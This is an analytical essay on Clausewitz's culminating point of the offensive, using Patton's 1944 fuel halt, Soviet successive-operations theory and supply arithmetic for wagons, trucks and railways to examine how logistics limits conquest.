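# The culminating point of the offensive: how supply limits conquest, and whether automation would change that

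## What an offensive consumes and what it means for one to culminate

An attack reaches its culminating point when the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what it holds. If it keeps attacking, it risks a heavy reversal. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz named this point in *On War* (1832). Attackers usually weaken as they advance because their supplies have further to travel, they have to guard the ground behind them, and the fighting uses up men and vehicles faster than replacements arrive.

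The American Third Army reached a limit of this sort in France in 1944. On 31 August, Lieutenant General George Patton's tanks crossed the Meuse River at Verdun and Commercy, over bridges that the retreating Germans had failed to blow up. The army's losses in the pursuit had been light, and across the whole front the Allies had about twice as many effective troops as the Germans and some twenty times as many tanks. Two days later Third Army had stopped. It needed about 400,000 gallons of gasoline a day, but on 30 August it had received 31,975, according to *The Halt at the Meuse*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the campaign. On 2 September two armored task forces set out from Verdun to feign an attack on Sedan. They ran out of gasoline before they got there, as *XX Corps Crossing the Moselle* records, and the next day their corps commander ordered them back.

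### What a force uses up

An army consumes food, fuel, ammunition, spare parts, vehicles and people at different rates and for different reasons. Food consumption is the steadiest. The U.S. Army's *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, an article on how units report their stocks, counts a full ration as three meals per soldier per day. At that rate, an army the size of Patton's, about 315,000 people, eats more than 900,000 meals a day whether it moves or sits still.

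Fuel use depends on movement. According to the same article, the vehicles of a freshly refuelled combined arms battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers built around tanks and infantry carriers, hold more than 24,000 gallons. In 1944 one of Patton's armored divisions burned roughly 100,000 gallons in a day of cross-country fighting.

Ammunition use depends on how hard the enemy resists. Third Army was not worried about shells while the Germans retreated, but a few weeks later, when the Germans made a stand along the frontier, the Allies were critically short of artillery ammunition. A pursuit and an assault therefore use up different supplies, and a supply plan made for one can fail in the other.

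Vehicles, including those that carry supplies, wear out with distance even when nobody shoots at them. In 1944 the German army still relied heavily on horses to haul supplies, and it lost 254,225 of them in August alone. By the end of that month, the American 90th Infantry Division had taken casualties equal to 59 percent of its authorized strength. The 4th Armored Division lost only about 400 armored infantrymen in July, but *The Halt at the Meuse* describes these trained men as irreplaceable.

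### What has to work for an advance to continue

An offensive needs production, transport, protection of the supply route, and replacement of losses to work together. A surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

Supplies were piling up on the Normandy beaches while Patton's tanks stood idle, so production was not what stopped him. Armies have also foraged, meaning they bought, requisitioned or plundered food from the country they passed through. Third Army did a little of this when it captured German army warehouses full of beef, sauerkraut and tinned fish around Reims, which freed some of the truck space that rations had been taking.

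The failure was in transport. A line of communication is the route that joins a force to its base and carries its supplies and replacements, and its throughput is the tonnage it delivers per day. Third Army's line ran mostly by road. Its trucks picked up their loads west of Paris or as far back as the beaches, and the average round trip took three days. Railways move far more, but only as far as the railhead, the forward end of the working track, where supplies pass to trucks, wagons or other carriers. On 31 August trains could run from Cherbourg to Chartres, but the first train for Third Army's zone did not start until 6 September.

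The Allies had caused part of the trouble themselves. Before the landings, their bombers had wrecked the railways west of the Seine to keep German reinforcements and supplies from reaching Normandy. Attacks on the routes, vehicles and depots that supply a force, rather than on the force itself, are called interdiction. The Allies then advanced into the damaged area and had to repair the railways. They could not quickly switch to other means of transport. The landing craft that might have brought locomotives ashore were carrying trucks. More than a thousand aircraft flew gasoline and rations to Third Army on 26 and 27 August, but aircraft were available only when the air forces did not need them for large operations of their own.

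A longer supply route is harder to protect. Third Army's front facing east was about ninety miles wide, but it had some 450 miles to watch when the line of the Loire was included, which it held as the right flank of the Allied armies. Patton relied on aircraft to help cover the exposed side. Clausewitz considered this burden part of any attack, because an advancing army needs the ground behind it and the attack cannot always protect that ground. The troops who guard it use food and fuel but do not add to the advance.

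The supply of replacement soldiers is also limited, and the causes can lie far from the battlefield. After five years of war the British could at most keep their existing divisions up to strength, so any growth in the Allied armies in northern France had to come from America. Germany's position was worse. In July Hitler ordered fifteen new divisions and filled them with recovered wounded, airmen, sailors, newly conscripted age groups and factory workers whom industry had until then been allowed to keep.

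### The definition, and what it leaves out

Clausewitz argued that an attacker starts with a superiority of force and gradually uses it up to make gains that it hopes to use in peace negotiations. The causes of this weakening include losses, the need to guard the rear and the distance to depots. Occasionally peace comes while the attacker still has some superiority. More often the attack reaches a point where the remaining forces are "just sufficient to maintain a defensive". If the attacker continues past that point, the enemy's reaction is commonly far more violent than the original attack.

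The definition compares the attacker's available strength, *S*, with the strength it would need to defend everything it has taken, *D*. The attack culminates when *S* falls to the level of *D*. Advancing tends to lower *S* through losses and thin supplies, and to raise *D* by lengthening the front and the route back to the attacker's bases. If the defender is collapsing faster than the attacker is weakening, *D* may drop, and the attacker can go further than its own condition would suggest.

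Modern doctrine uses a looser test. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines culmination as the time and place at which a force "no longer has the capability to continue an operation under ...". It also applies the term to defenders, who culminate when they can neither counterattack nor hold without help. An army that has run out of fuel has culminated under NATO's definition, even if no enemy nearby is fit to attack it, but not under Clausewitz's as long as it can hold its ground. Clausewitz's definition is more useful for thinking about conquest because it covers the most dangerous case, in which an army is still moving and winning but could no longer survive a serious counterattack.

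That case is hard to recognise at the time. Clausewitz thought that finding the point took fine judgment and that often "all hangs on the silken thread of imagination". Saradzhyan (2022), in *Has Russia Reached Its 'Culminating Point' in Ukraine?*, collected sixteen statements by officers and analysts, most of them saying that Russia's offensive had culminated or was about to. Ten dated from March 2022. Russia did begin pulling back from Kyiv late that month, but the forecasts continued through the spring while Russian forces took nearly all that remained of the Luhansk region. Saradzhyan notes that some of the early forecasts may have used a looser definition than Clausewitz's. Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kharkiv region that September suggests that some of the later ones were right but premature.

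An operational pause is a deliberate halt to bring up supplies and replacements before the attack resumes, and from the outside it can look exactly like culmination. On 2 September 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, told his subordinates that Patton's Third Army and its neighbour would stay "generally static" until they had built up enough gasoline. Patton's leading units could not have gone far by then anyway. More fuel came within days, and on 4 September Patton ordered a corps to take the city of Nancy, as *Nancy (5-29 September 1944)* recounts. The halt therefore turned out to be a pause, even though the army had run out of fuel before anyone ordered it to stop.

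Whether a pause helps the attacker depends on which side gains more from it. NATO warns planners that if both sides use a pause to rest, reinforce and replenish, the attacker may gain nothing or end up worse off. The Institute for the Study of War reports in *Assessing the Significance of the Current Russian and Ukrainian Operations* that pauses in the war in Ukraine have repeatedly given the other side a chance to contest and seize the initiative. Third Army was lucky that the Germans opposite were too weak to strike its stranded and scattered units. Even so, the campaign that followed lasted sixteen weeks and had little of August's speed.

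Culmination also differs from defeat in battle. Patton's army stopped after a month of victories, while an attacker that loses a battle may still be strong enough to try again.

Culmination also doesn't mean that the state behind the army is exhausted. Britain was running out of men in September 1944 even as its tanks raced for Brussels and Antwerp, while other states have been able to keep mounting new attacks after many had stalled. *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine*, published by the U.S. Army War College, describes how Russia was pressing along a broad front by 2025 without counting on a breakthrough. In a war like that, one stalled attack settles little, and much depends on which state runs short of soldiers, money or will.

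An attack can culminate without the war ending. In Clausewitz's account, an attacker who reaches the culminating point still has to wait for peace, which the enemy may not offer. Clausewitz used a separate term, the culminating point of victory, for the same limit applied to a whole war. Past that point, further success weakens the winner.

### Taking, holding and destroying

People often use the word "conquest" for several outcomes that have very different supply needs. Taking territory means driving the enemy's forces off it. Holding it means keeping control afterwards, against the enemy's army and often against the inhabitants. An attacker can also kill people and destroy things without taking or holding territory.

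An advancing army can quickly leave behind territory it does not hold. By September 1944 Third Army's leading units were nearly five hundred miles east of Brest, yet one of its corps was still in Brittany besieging the port, and more than 230,000 Germans had shut themselves in fortresses across western France. A map based only on the furthest advance would have shown most of that area as Allied.

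International law has a test for whether an army holds territory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation*, describes occupation as effective control, without consent, over territory to which the controlling state has no sovereign title. The underlying rule, Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, counts territory as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". Ferraro (2012) finds that wording "somewhat vague" and says it is hard to settle in practice whether an occupation exists. Still, such authority needs people or machines on the spot, and they need supplies for as long as they stay.

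Destroying a place can take far less supply than conquering it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates the power to seize and hold from the power to hurt. Opposing armies can stop each other from taking territory, but being able to hurt an enemy does not stop the enemy from hurting you. He observed during the Cold War that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Hawaii, New York or Chicago, but nobody doubted that it might destroy people and buildings there. Occupying Chicago would have meant supplying an army across an ocean for years, while wrecking the city required only that some weapons reach it once.

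A threat of destruction can win territory that an army could not take, or could take only with heavy losses, if the opposing government gives in. Schelling's examples include Denmark, which submitted to Germany in the Second World War and came through it almost unharmed by European standards. But a threat works only if someone is left to comply. Direct force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the victim, which Schelling says includes extermination. A limit on how far armies can advance therefore does not necessarily limit how many people an attacker can kill.

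### Two questions, and what could answer them

How firmly has supply limited the ability to take territory, to hold it, and to kill or destroy? Would those limits remain under self-sustaining machine logistics, in which machines extract materials, make, move and repair other machines, and supply their energy, all without human labour?

No single kind of evidence answers both questions. Clausewitz's theory explains why an attack should weaken, but not how fast. Supply calculations can estimate the rate. One such measure is the loss-of-strength gradient, the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for the rate at which a state's usable strength falls with distance from home. These estimates depend on their assumptions, and armies improvise. A calculation for Third Army that left out the airlift and the warehouses at Reims would have predicted a halt too soon.

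Campaign histories show what happened to particular armies, usually for several reasons at once. They tend to cover famous disasters, and participants and historians dispute the causes for decades, as they have with Patton's halt. Statistical studies cover many more wars, but governments choose which wars to start, so most invasions that distance would have made hopeless never happened and are missing from the data. Laboratory games and simulations avoid this problem by changing one factor at a time, but the researchers write the rules.

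The war in Ukraine provides evidence of how drones and ground robots carry and attack supplies under fire, but it is only one war, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the two armies fighting it. Engineering and economic studies of automated production bear most directly on whether automation would change how supply limits conquest. They can estimate how much of itself a system of machines could build and how quickly it could grow, but most of them assume that nobody is attacking the site.

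## Clausewitz's argument that attacks weaken as they advance

Clausewitz thought that defence was the stronger form of war and that every attack included some defence. An advancing army has to stop each night, and sometimes for longer to collect food and wait for reinforcements, and it must defend itself whenever it stops. It also has to protect the territory behind it. In Book VII of *On War*, Clausewitz calls this defensive element the attack's "original sin", because it uses up time and troops without adding to the attack's force. The attacker also defends itself under worse conditions than the defender does. After a day's march, the defender camps in a position it has chosen and prepared, while the attacker camps on unfamiliar ground. During a longer halt, the defender is close to its fortresses and stores, while the attacker is as exposed as "a bird on a tree".

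### Seven causes of decline

The fourth chapter of Book VII lists seven things that reduce an attacker's strength. The attacker has to occupy the enemy's country, which is the object of the attack. It has to guard the ground behind it to keep its line of communication open. It loses soldiers to battle and sickness. It moves further from its depots of supplies and reinforcements. It has to besiege or blockade fortresses. Its own side relaxes its efforts, and its allies may desert it.

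Of these causes, only the distance to the depots and the guarding of the route have much to do with supply. Occupation and sieges take soldiers away from the front without harming them, and the last two causes are largely political. Most of the causes would still weaken an army with perfect supply, so better logistics alone would not let it advance indefinitely.

### Gains set against losses

An advance also strengthens the attacker. In "On the Culminating Point of Victory", the essay printed at the end of Book VII, Clausewitz lists seven gains and five losses and discusses how each changes as the army advances.

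| | Effect of the advance | How it develops |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The enemy's army usually loses more than the attacker's | Against a good army the gap is widest just after the defeat and then closes; against a poor one it may keep growing |
| Gain | The enemy loses depots, stores and bridges | Depends on where they happen to be |
| Gain | The enemy loses provinces, and the new forces they would have raised | Counts only once a quarter or a third of the country lies behind the attacker |
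| Gain | The attacker lives at the enemy's expense | Grows with the advance, but works slowly |
| Gain | The enemy's administration breaks down | Counts only after a deep advance that cuts some provinces off |
| Gain | The enemy's allies leave, and others join the attacker | Probably grows |
| Gain | The enemy loses heart | Probably grows |
| Loss | The attacker has to besiege, blockade or watch fortresses | Grows |
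| Loss | The attacker has to garrison hostile country | Grows |
| Loss | The attacker moves away from its resources while the enemy falls back on its own | Grows |
| Loss | Other powers come to the enemy's aid | Probably grows, but depends on existing alliances |
| Loss | The enemy tries harder and the winner relaxes | Depends on the people, the government and the country |

The attacker loses more strength than it gains, mainly because the gains from conquered provinces arrive late and indirectly, while the demands of fortresses, garrisons and distance begin early and grow. Clausewitz warned commanders not to take risks in the expectation of those gains. To neutralise a fortress near its line of communication, the attacker has to leave behind at least twice the strength of the garrison, and half of that garrison may be people who had taken no part in the war before. The line also has two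 long sides that the enemy can raid from any direction. Clausewitz thought this danger grew faster than the distance, because a long and poorly guarded line tempts the enemy to attack it.

Even so, the balance of gains and losses can favour the attacker. Clausewitz accepted that the defender could lose as much strength as the attacker or more, though he thought the defender rarely lost more. He also pointed out that the comparison should include only the forces at the front or at the decisive points, so a large army spread over a conquered country may count for little.

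Politics can strengthen or weaken the attacker. When a large state with small allies is beaten, the allies usually desert it quickly, and the attacker gets stronger with every blow. When the victim is a small state, protectors tend to appear once its existence is in danger. Defeat may terrify a population into dropping its weapons, or it may rouse everyone to take them up. Clausewitz thought that changing alliances would probably affect the attacker more, for better or worse, as the army advanced.

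### The lamp

Distance weakens an attacking army mostly by slowing the replacement of its losses. Clausewitz compares a conquering army to the light of a lamp, which shrinks as the oil sinks away from the flame and eventually goes out. The army is always losing strength, and its replacements have farther to travel as it advances.

An advancing army can weaken even if no replacements are lost on the road, because they take time to catch up with it. Suppose a base sends out 1,000 replacements a day, who march 25 kilometres a day towards a front that is moving away at 15. They gain 10 kilometres a day on the army, so only 400 reach it each day. The other 600 add to the number still on the road. In general, if the base sends *R* replacements a day, the front moves at speed *v* and the replacements travel at speed *u*, then *R*(1 − *v*/*u*) arrive each day. When the army halts, *v* falls to zero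 and arrivals return to 1,000 a day. This helps to explain Clausewitz's observation that an attacker often recovers strength after a rest.

An army can try to avoid this problem by taking what it needs from the conquered country. Clausewitz thought that rich provinces could greatly reduce the problem but never remove it, because some things can come only from home, "men in particular". Local supplies are also slower and less certain to arrive than supplies from home. An army abroad finds it harder to meet sudden needs and takes longer to discover mistakes. The need for men from home matters most for an attacker that might one day replace soldiers with machines, because captured supplies cannot make up for a shortage of people who will fight.

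### When to spend the last of the advantage

Clausewitz thought an attacker could be right to press on even though every step weakens the attack. He saw superiority as only a means to subdue the enemy or to take territory that will count when the two sides make peace. The enemy may fall before the attacker's superiority runs out, and if bringing the enemy down takes all of that superiority, holding some back would be a mistake.

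This limits the idea to certain kinds of war. Clausewitz believed that campaigns between "civilised nations" in which superiority led without interruption to the enemy's fall had occurred only since Napoleon. Earlier campaigns had ended with the winning army looking for a place where it could simply hold its own. He expected a culminating point in every future war that did not aim to overthrow the enemy, and thought most wars would be of that kind.

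The length of an advance doesn't show whether the attacker went too far, because the same march can be sensible or ruinous depending on whether the enemy is about to give in. Clausewitz, who saw the 1812 campaign at first hand, thought the capture of Moscow would almost certainly have brought Napoleon peace if he had also destroyed the Russian army.

### Why going too far costs so much

Clausewitz saw that his view of defence as the stronger form of war seemed to contradict his warning against advancing too far. If defence is stronger, an army too weak to keep attacking should still be able to defend, so an attacker could advance until it had to stop and then safely hold its gains.

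Clausewitz argues that an exhausted attacker has lost most of the advantages that make defenders strong. A defender normally has the use of the ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the people and the advantage of waiting for the other side to act. The exhausted attacker still has the use of the ground. But it usually has no prepared theatre, because it has only just arrived and often stands at the tip of a triangle of territory deep in enemy country, and the people are now against it.

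The advantage of waiting shrinks too, because an enemy who has lost territory has a strong reason to act. Clausewitz's example is the Austrian commander Daun, who left Frederick the Great of Prussia alone while Frederick's army was in Silesia and Saxony. Clausewitz thought Daun would never have done so in Bohemia, which was Austrian territory.

The reaction is violent partly because the conquered country is not organised to support the army that now has to retreat through it, and partly because of the effect on morale. The troops expected another victory, so a serious defeat depresses them just as the enemy becomes bold, and this adds to the losses on the retreat. The side that had been winning is then usually glad to give up its conquests if it can keep all its own land.

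Commanders go too far because the success that uses up their strength also hides the loss. Their object is territory, so they naturally continue as long as their army is still superior. A commander set on a goal is also slow to respond to reasons for stopping. Clausewitz compares the attacker to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to go on than to stop. But he thought most generals stop short, because the number of things they have to guess at and the weight of responsibility make them cautious. Bold and enterprising commanders are the ones who overshoot, and their campaigns are also the ones people remember.

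### Whether anyone can find the point in time

A commander has to guess whether the enemy's army will fight harder or collapse after the first blow, how much losing a province will hurt the enemy, and which foreign governments will be frightened or provoked. Clausewitz offers no formula for this. In *Clausewitz and the Culmination Point of Victory*, the German colonel von Kirchbach (1989) concluded that it is useless to look for recipes in *On War*, because the book teaches a way of thinking.

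Vego (2000), in *Operational Overreach and the Culmination Point*, reports that the strategist Colin Gray discounted the concept's usefulness in "Why Strategy Is Difficult", a 1999 article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in the same journal that the concept had proved valuable in explaining how campaigns went. This only partly answers Gray, because historians explain campaigns after they are over, while a commander needs to recognise the culminating point in time to stop. Vego also concedes that the factors involved are largely unquantifiable.

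Vego's own examples partly support the sceptics. By early July 1942 Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army had stalled at El Alamein in Egypt, with a supply line some 1,600 miles long, compared with about 100 miles for the British. Rommel had 26 working tanks left, and on 3 July he told his troops to dig in. A few days later, after a rest, he attacked again and failed, using up men and equipment he badly needed in the autumn. Vego says that neither side foresaw or acknowledged the culminating point, although the signs were there. But Rommel's order to dig in suggests that he did recognise it, at least briefly, before changing his mind.

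In the Franco-Prussian War, the French failed to notice that the German offensive had culminated. The invasion stalled in September 1870 with almost half the German army tied up in the sieges of Paris and Metz, while the French were raising new armies in the south. Metz's surrender in late October saved the Germans. By mid-December, in Vego's judgment, they had culminated again and had too few troops to follow up their victories on the Somme and the Loire. The French could not take advantage, Paris fell, and Germany won the war.

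This example fits Clausewitz's argument poorly. By his reasoning, an attacker that reached its limit twice should have been in great danger, but the violent reaction never came. His balance sheet does allow for the explanation that the French were declining even faster. But a list with entries on both sides can be made to fit any outcome once the outcome is known, because a defeat can be explained by saying the attacker passed its culminating point and a victory by saying the enemy was weaker than it looked. The argument can be used to predict an outcome only if someone estimates the quantities beforehand.

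The charge that culmination can be recognised only afterwards is therefore partly right, but too strong. A commander can count tanks, trucks and replacements and see whether the numbers are rising or falling. But the exact point also depends on the enemy's remaining strength and will, which the commander can't count. The analysts who repeatedly declared in spring 2022 that Russia's offensive had culminated had the same difficulty.

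The difficulty also increases with the scale of the question. Von Kirchbach ties the culminating point of the attack to a campaign and the forces available at once or soon. He ties the culminating point of victory to a whole war and everything a country or alliance can raise over a long period. He admits he can't prove that Clausewitz intended this distinction, but it is useful because a staff can estimate how much fuel it will have next week far better than which allies its country will have next year.

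A rough estimate of the culminating point can still improve a plan. Clausewitz wanted commanders to consider it when they framed a campaign, before the attack gained momentum. Vego recommends limiting the number of intermediate objectives, keeping fresh reserves and scheduling pauses between objectives, none of which requires knowing the exact day the army would run down.

### Culmination applied to defenders

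The US Army added the culminating point to its main manual, *FM 100-5, Operations*, in 1986, but defined it only for attackers. The 1993 edition extended it to defenders, who culminated when they could no longer launch a counteroffensive or defend successfully. NATO uses similar wording today.

In *Climax or Conclusion* (1993), Flynn, a US Army major, questioned the change. Flynn noted that all six of the manual's historical examples were offensives, so none illustrated its definition for defenders. One example was Patton's halt in 1944. Flynn followed the strategist Bernard Brodie in calling it an operational pause, and argued that Eisenhower stopped Patton's advance before it culminated. The fuel records fit this argument poorly, since the tanks had stopped before Eisenhower gave the order.

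More seriously, Clausewitz had already written about a defender's culminating point, in Book VI, and meant something else by it. In the passage that Flynn quotes, a defender gains by waiting as long as it is growing stronger and the attacker is weakening. Eventually the defender's own losses accumulate until waiting brings no further benefit, and it has to decide and act. Clausewitz therefore used the term for the time when a defender should strike back, while the 1993 manual uses it for the time when a defender can't.

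Flynn examined three hard-pressed defences, at Little Round Top in 1863, Ypres in 1914 and the Imjin River in 1951. He concluded that good leadership can keep a force fighting beyond what the manual calls culmination, and that in tactics culmination is better understood as a switch from attack to defence, or from defence to counterattack. Vego's version is closer to Clausewitz than the manual's, because he places the defender's culminating point where further waiting and losses stop improving the defender's position relative to the attacker.

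Clausewitz's sense of culmination is more useful for judging whether a conquest will last. An attacker that has culminated is in danger only if the defender still has the strength to counterattack and does so at roughly the right moment. France in 1870 met neither condition. If both armies weaken together, the front stays where it is and the attacker keeps what it has taken.

### Successive operations

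Soviet officers in the 1920s treated exhaustion as something to plan for, drawing on two of their own campaigns. N. Varfolomeyev compared the two in a 1928 article, which Orenstein (1990) translated in *Selected Readings in the History of Soviet Operational Art*.

In the Russian Civil War the Red Army chased Admiral Kolchak's forces across more than 2,500 kilometres in three and a half months and grew stronger as it advanced. Workers from the Urals and rebellious Siberian peasants replaced its losses, grain districts fed it, and captured warehouses provided uniforms and munitions. Clausewitz had said that men could come only from home, but in a civil war an army can also recruit from its own countrymen in the territory it takes from the enemy. Soviet commanders drew the broader lesson that an army could advance as much as 200 kilometres a week and find what it needed ahead of it.

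The Red Army's offensive against Poland failed in 1920. It gained volunteers in Belorussia but none in Poland. Repair crews restored 12 to 20 kilometres of railway a day, which more or less kept up with the troops, but there were too few locomotives, and reinforcements and ammunition sat in trains far behind the front. Divisions reached the Vistula with 3,000 infantry at most. Some in the Red Army had recognised the danger in time and wanted to halt at the river Bug to reorganise the rear and fill up the ranks, but the high command refused. A Polish counteroffensive then drove the Red Army back past the Bug.

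Mikhail Tukhachevsky commanded the front that lost at Warsaw in 1920, and the defeat shaped his later thinking. In 1923 he argued that no single blow could destroy a modern army, and that it would take a series of offensives joined by continuous pursuit. Thompson (2017), in *Miracle on the Vistula*, counts the defeat as the new Soviet state's first unequivocal one and notes that Soviet authors published more than 250 studies of the war in the following decade.

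Alexander Svechin, a professor at the Red Army's academy, defined an operation as an act of war in which forces work without interruption, in one area, towards one intermediate aim. Under this definition, a war was a chain of operations, each with a goal that an army could reach before its strength ran out. Svechin expected attrition to decide the next war, while Tukhachevsky wanted to annihilate the enemy.

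Another Soviet theorist, Vladimir Triandafillov, put figures on the chain for a front, meaning a group of armies under one command.

| Stage | Depth (km) | Pace (km per day) | Duration (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial operation | 30–50 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Pursuit | 150–200 | 8–10 | 18–20 |
| Decisive operation | 30–50 | 6–7 | 5–6 |

The whole series would cover about 250 kilometres in a month. Even the pursuit would go at less than half the speed of the chase after Kolchak. The hardest part would come last, when the enemy had fallen back on its reserves and had no more room to retreat. Triandafillov therefore wanted the attacker's effort to increase towards the end, when Clausewitz would expect the attack to be weakest. This required fresh troops and supplies to keep coming forward throughout.

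By the mid-1930s the Red Army had more tanks, aircraft and motor transport, and its theorists merged the three stages into a single "deep operation". They hoped to destroy a large enemy force in one continuous effort, over a shorter distance and in less time, before it could escape and recover.

Soviet commanders still went too far despite the theory. In early 1943 they pursued the Germans across southern Russia on a 750-mile front, advancing as far as 435 miles in places, until a German counteroffensive drove them back. Vego blames worn-out troops, poor supply, a lack of reserves and a high command that mistook the German moves for a general retreat. Even successful operations of this kind used up many men and resources. An article on HistoryNet argues that they suited the Soviet Union because it had a huge population, vast resources and a willingness to accept heavy casualties, and that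 other countries probably could not have fought the same way.

In 1928 Varfolomeyev thought that prolonged offensives were possible in principle, but that each one's success would depend on supply, and so on how well its rear was organised. Students at the academy had to plan an entire army operation on paper, down to the wire and posts for its communications, with "everything based on calculation, nothing based on faith".

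## The arithmetic of supply over distance

Before railways, nearly everything that could carry food to an army also ate food. Boats were the exception, but they could go only where there was a river or a coast. A soldier needs about 1.4 kg of food a day and can carry about ten days' worth on top of weapons and kit. At 12 miles a day, that lasts for 120 miles. To go further, the army has to bring porters, pack animals or wagon teams, which also need food.

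The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, works out how long different carriers could live on their own loads. A mule carries about 130 kg and eats 2.25 kg of barley a day if it can also graze, so it would finish its load in about 57 days. Without grass it needs another 4.5 kg of hay a day and would finish in about 20. A one-tonne wagonload would feed two horses and a driver for about 100 days with good grazing and half that without. These figures assume that the soldiers eat none of the load and that the army finds water on the way. If soldiers had to carry their own water, at 3 kg a day, a pack that could hold ten days of food would hold only about three days of food and water.

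Feeding soldiers from the wagons makes these times much shorter. Devereaux reports the historian Kenneth Chase's calculation for thirty infantrymen who find no food along the way but have grass and water for their horses. One two-horse wagon carrying 1,400 pounds raises their range from 120 miles to 240. Reaching about 400 miles takes six wagons, and doubling the range again would take more wagons than men.

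Each extra wagon helps less than the one before, because it adds a single load of food but increases what is eaten every day. The number of days the food lasts is the total load divided by daily consumption. If each of Chase's wagons uses 10 kg a day, the thirty men have food for about 10 days with no wagon, 20 with one, 42 with six and 57 with thirty. No number of wagons can get them to 64 days, because by then each team would have eaten its own load. An army that has to march home across the same bare country can go only half as far.

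In *Firearms*, Chase (2003) uses this limit to explain why richer and more populous farming states did not conquer the nomads of the steppe and the desert. When threatened, the nomads could withdraw beyond the range of those states' armies. Mongol warriors could live for long periods on dried milk, dried meat and their horses' blood, as long as the horses had grass and water. An army could avoid the limit by living off the farmland it crossed, but the steppe had little farmland.

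### Wagons that have to come back

An army can carry its supplies with it in wagons or send the wagons back and forth to a depot. Davie (2021), in *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies*, reports a comparison of the two methods that John G. Moore published in 1960. A typical American Civil War army with 4,105 wagons could operate about 160 km from its depot if the wagons shuttled. If it took them all along, it could march about 280 km because the wagons did not have to return for more, but it then had to reach a new source of supply at the end of the march or face ruin.

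During the Seven Years War, Prince Ferdinand of Brunswick's army needed 600 wagonloads a day from a magazine, or supply depot, 135 km away. Wagons covered about 30 km a day, and Ferdinand divided the route into four one-day stages. At any time, 2,400 wagons would be travelling to the army and another 2,400 returning, before allowing for rest days. All of Hesse could provide only 2,400 wagons. With that number, he could bring up half the supplies he needed, or all of them about half as far.

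Horse-drawn convoys were also only slightly faster than the armies they followed, so they relied on long halts to catch up, much as Clausewitz's replacements did. Davie calculates that the allied armies in the War of the Spanish Succession marched on 1.4 days a week while on campaign and covered 22 km. A Union army in 1863–64 marched on 4.2 days a week and covered 69 km. It went hardly farther on each day's march but halted on fewer days, so its convoys had less time to catch up.

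### Trucks

A truck that drives *k* kilometres a day can make *k*/(2*d*) round trips a day to a front *d* kilometres away, since each trip covers the distance twice. If each truck carries *P* tonnes, a fleet of *N* trucks delivers

*N* × *P* × *k* / (2*d*) tonnes a day.

As an illustration, take 1,000 trucks that each carry 5 tonnes and drive 200 km a day.

| Distance to the front (km) | Round trip (days) | Delivery (tonnes per day) |
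|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 |

An army that needs 2,000 tonnes a day to keep attacking stalls 250 km from its base. If it needs only 1,000 tonnes a day to defend itself, its trucks can support it up to 500 km out, so between 250 and 500 km it can hold its ground but can't sustain an attack. NATO's definition would put the culminating point at 250 km. Clausewitz's would put it nearer 500 km, if supply were the only thing weakening the army. An army that covers the second 250 km on captured fuel or its last reserves can end up where its trucks can barely sustain it.

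The trucks' own fuel makes little difference to how far they can supply an advance. A truck that burns 50 litres per 100 km uses about 420 kg of fuel on a 1,000 km round trip, equal to 8 percent of its load. The fleet of 1,000 trucks burns about 84 tonnes a day, whatever the distance to the front, and carrying that fuel brings the stalling point back from 250 km to 240 km. A horse-drawn wagon would take 33 days to make the same 1,000 km trip, and its horses and driver would eat about a third of a one-tonne load, even with good grazing.

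The main limits on a truck-supplied army are therefore the number of trucks and the time each round trip takes. Delivering 2,000 tonnes a day takes 1,000 trucks at 250 km, 2,000 at 500 km and 4,000 at 1,000 km. With enough trucks, an army can be supplied much further away than with wagons, whose maximum range does not increase with their number. Round trips in Patton's Third Army took three days in 1944, so each tonne delivered per day required three tonnes of truck capacity.

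Loading and unloading also lengthen the round trip. If trucks operate ten hours a day, travel at 20 km an hour and spend two and a half hours per trip loading and unloading, deliveries at 100 km fall from 5,000 tonnes to 4,000, but at 500 km they fall only from 1,000 to about 950. Faster loading therefore helps most on short routes, while on long ones an army gains more from better roads or a second shift of drivers.

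Soviet armies in the Second World War planned around a shortage of trucks. According to Davie, a typical army of 55,000 men in the middle of the war had about 300 supply trucks, which could lift 700 tonnes at a time. That was enough for its everyday needs up to 75 km from the railhead. But an offensive used about 9,000 tonnes of ammunition, or nearly thirteen full lifts, just to break through the enemy's front. For two weeks before the attack, the army borrowed most of its combat units' vehicles to build up stocks near the front line. Once the attack began, it relied for about twelve days mostly on supplies that horse-drawn wagons carried alongside the infantry, while trucks shuttled forward from the old front line. Soviet theory limited the depth of each operation, which is consistent with these figures.

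### Breakdown and attack

Breakdowns and interdiction reduce *N*, the number of working trucks. If a fifth of the fleet is under repair, the stalling point in the example falls from 250 km to 200. Permanent losses do more harm because they accumulate. Suppose the fleet loses one truck to wear or enemy action for every 10,000 km driven. A fleet of 1,000 trucks drives a total of 200,000 km a day, so it loses 20 trucks, or 2 percent, on the first day.

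An army could reach its culminating point while standing still. If its lost trucks were not replaced, an army 200 km from its base would begin to run short of supplies after eleven days. After thirty days it would have about 545 trucks left, enough to supply it at the full rate only up to 136 km from the base.

The fleet loses more trucks per tonne delivered as distance increases, even if every stretch of road is equally dangerous. At 100 km it delivers 250 tonnes for each truck it loses, but at 500 km it delivers only 50. An enemy can also reduce deliveries without destroying any trucks. If air attacks force the convoys to drive only at night and halve the distance they cover each day, the advance stalls at half the distance. Escorts and repair crews can limit the damage, but they also use supplies.

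### Railways and ships

A railway's capacity depends mainly on how many trains the track can take in a day and how fast crews can unload them. A longer line needs more locomotives and wagons, but it can deliver nearly as much per day as a short one. In 1864 a mostly single-track railway running 473 miles back to Louisville supplied the Union army advancing on Atlanta. It could deliver about 1,600 short tons a day, and it supported 100,000 men and 35,000 animals for 196 days.

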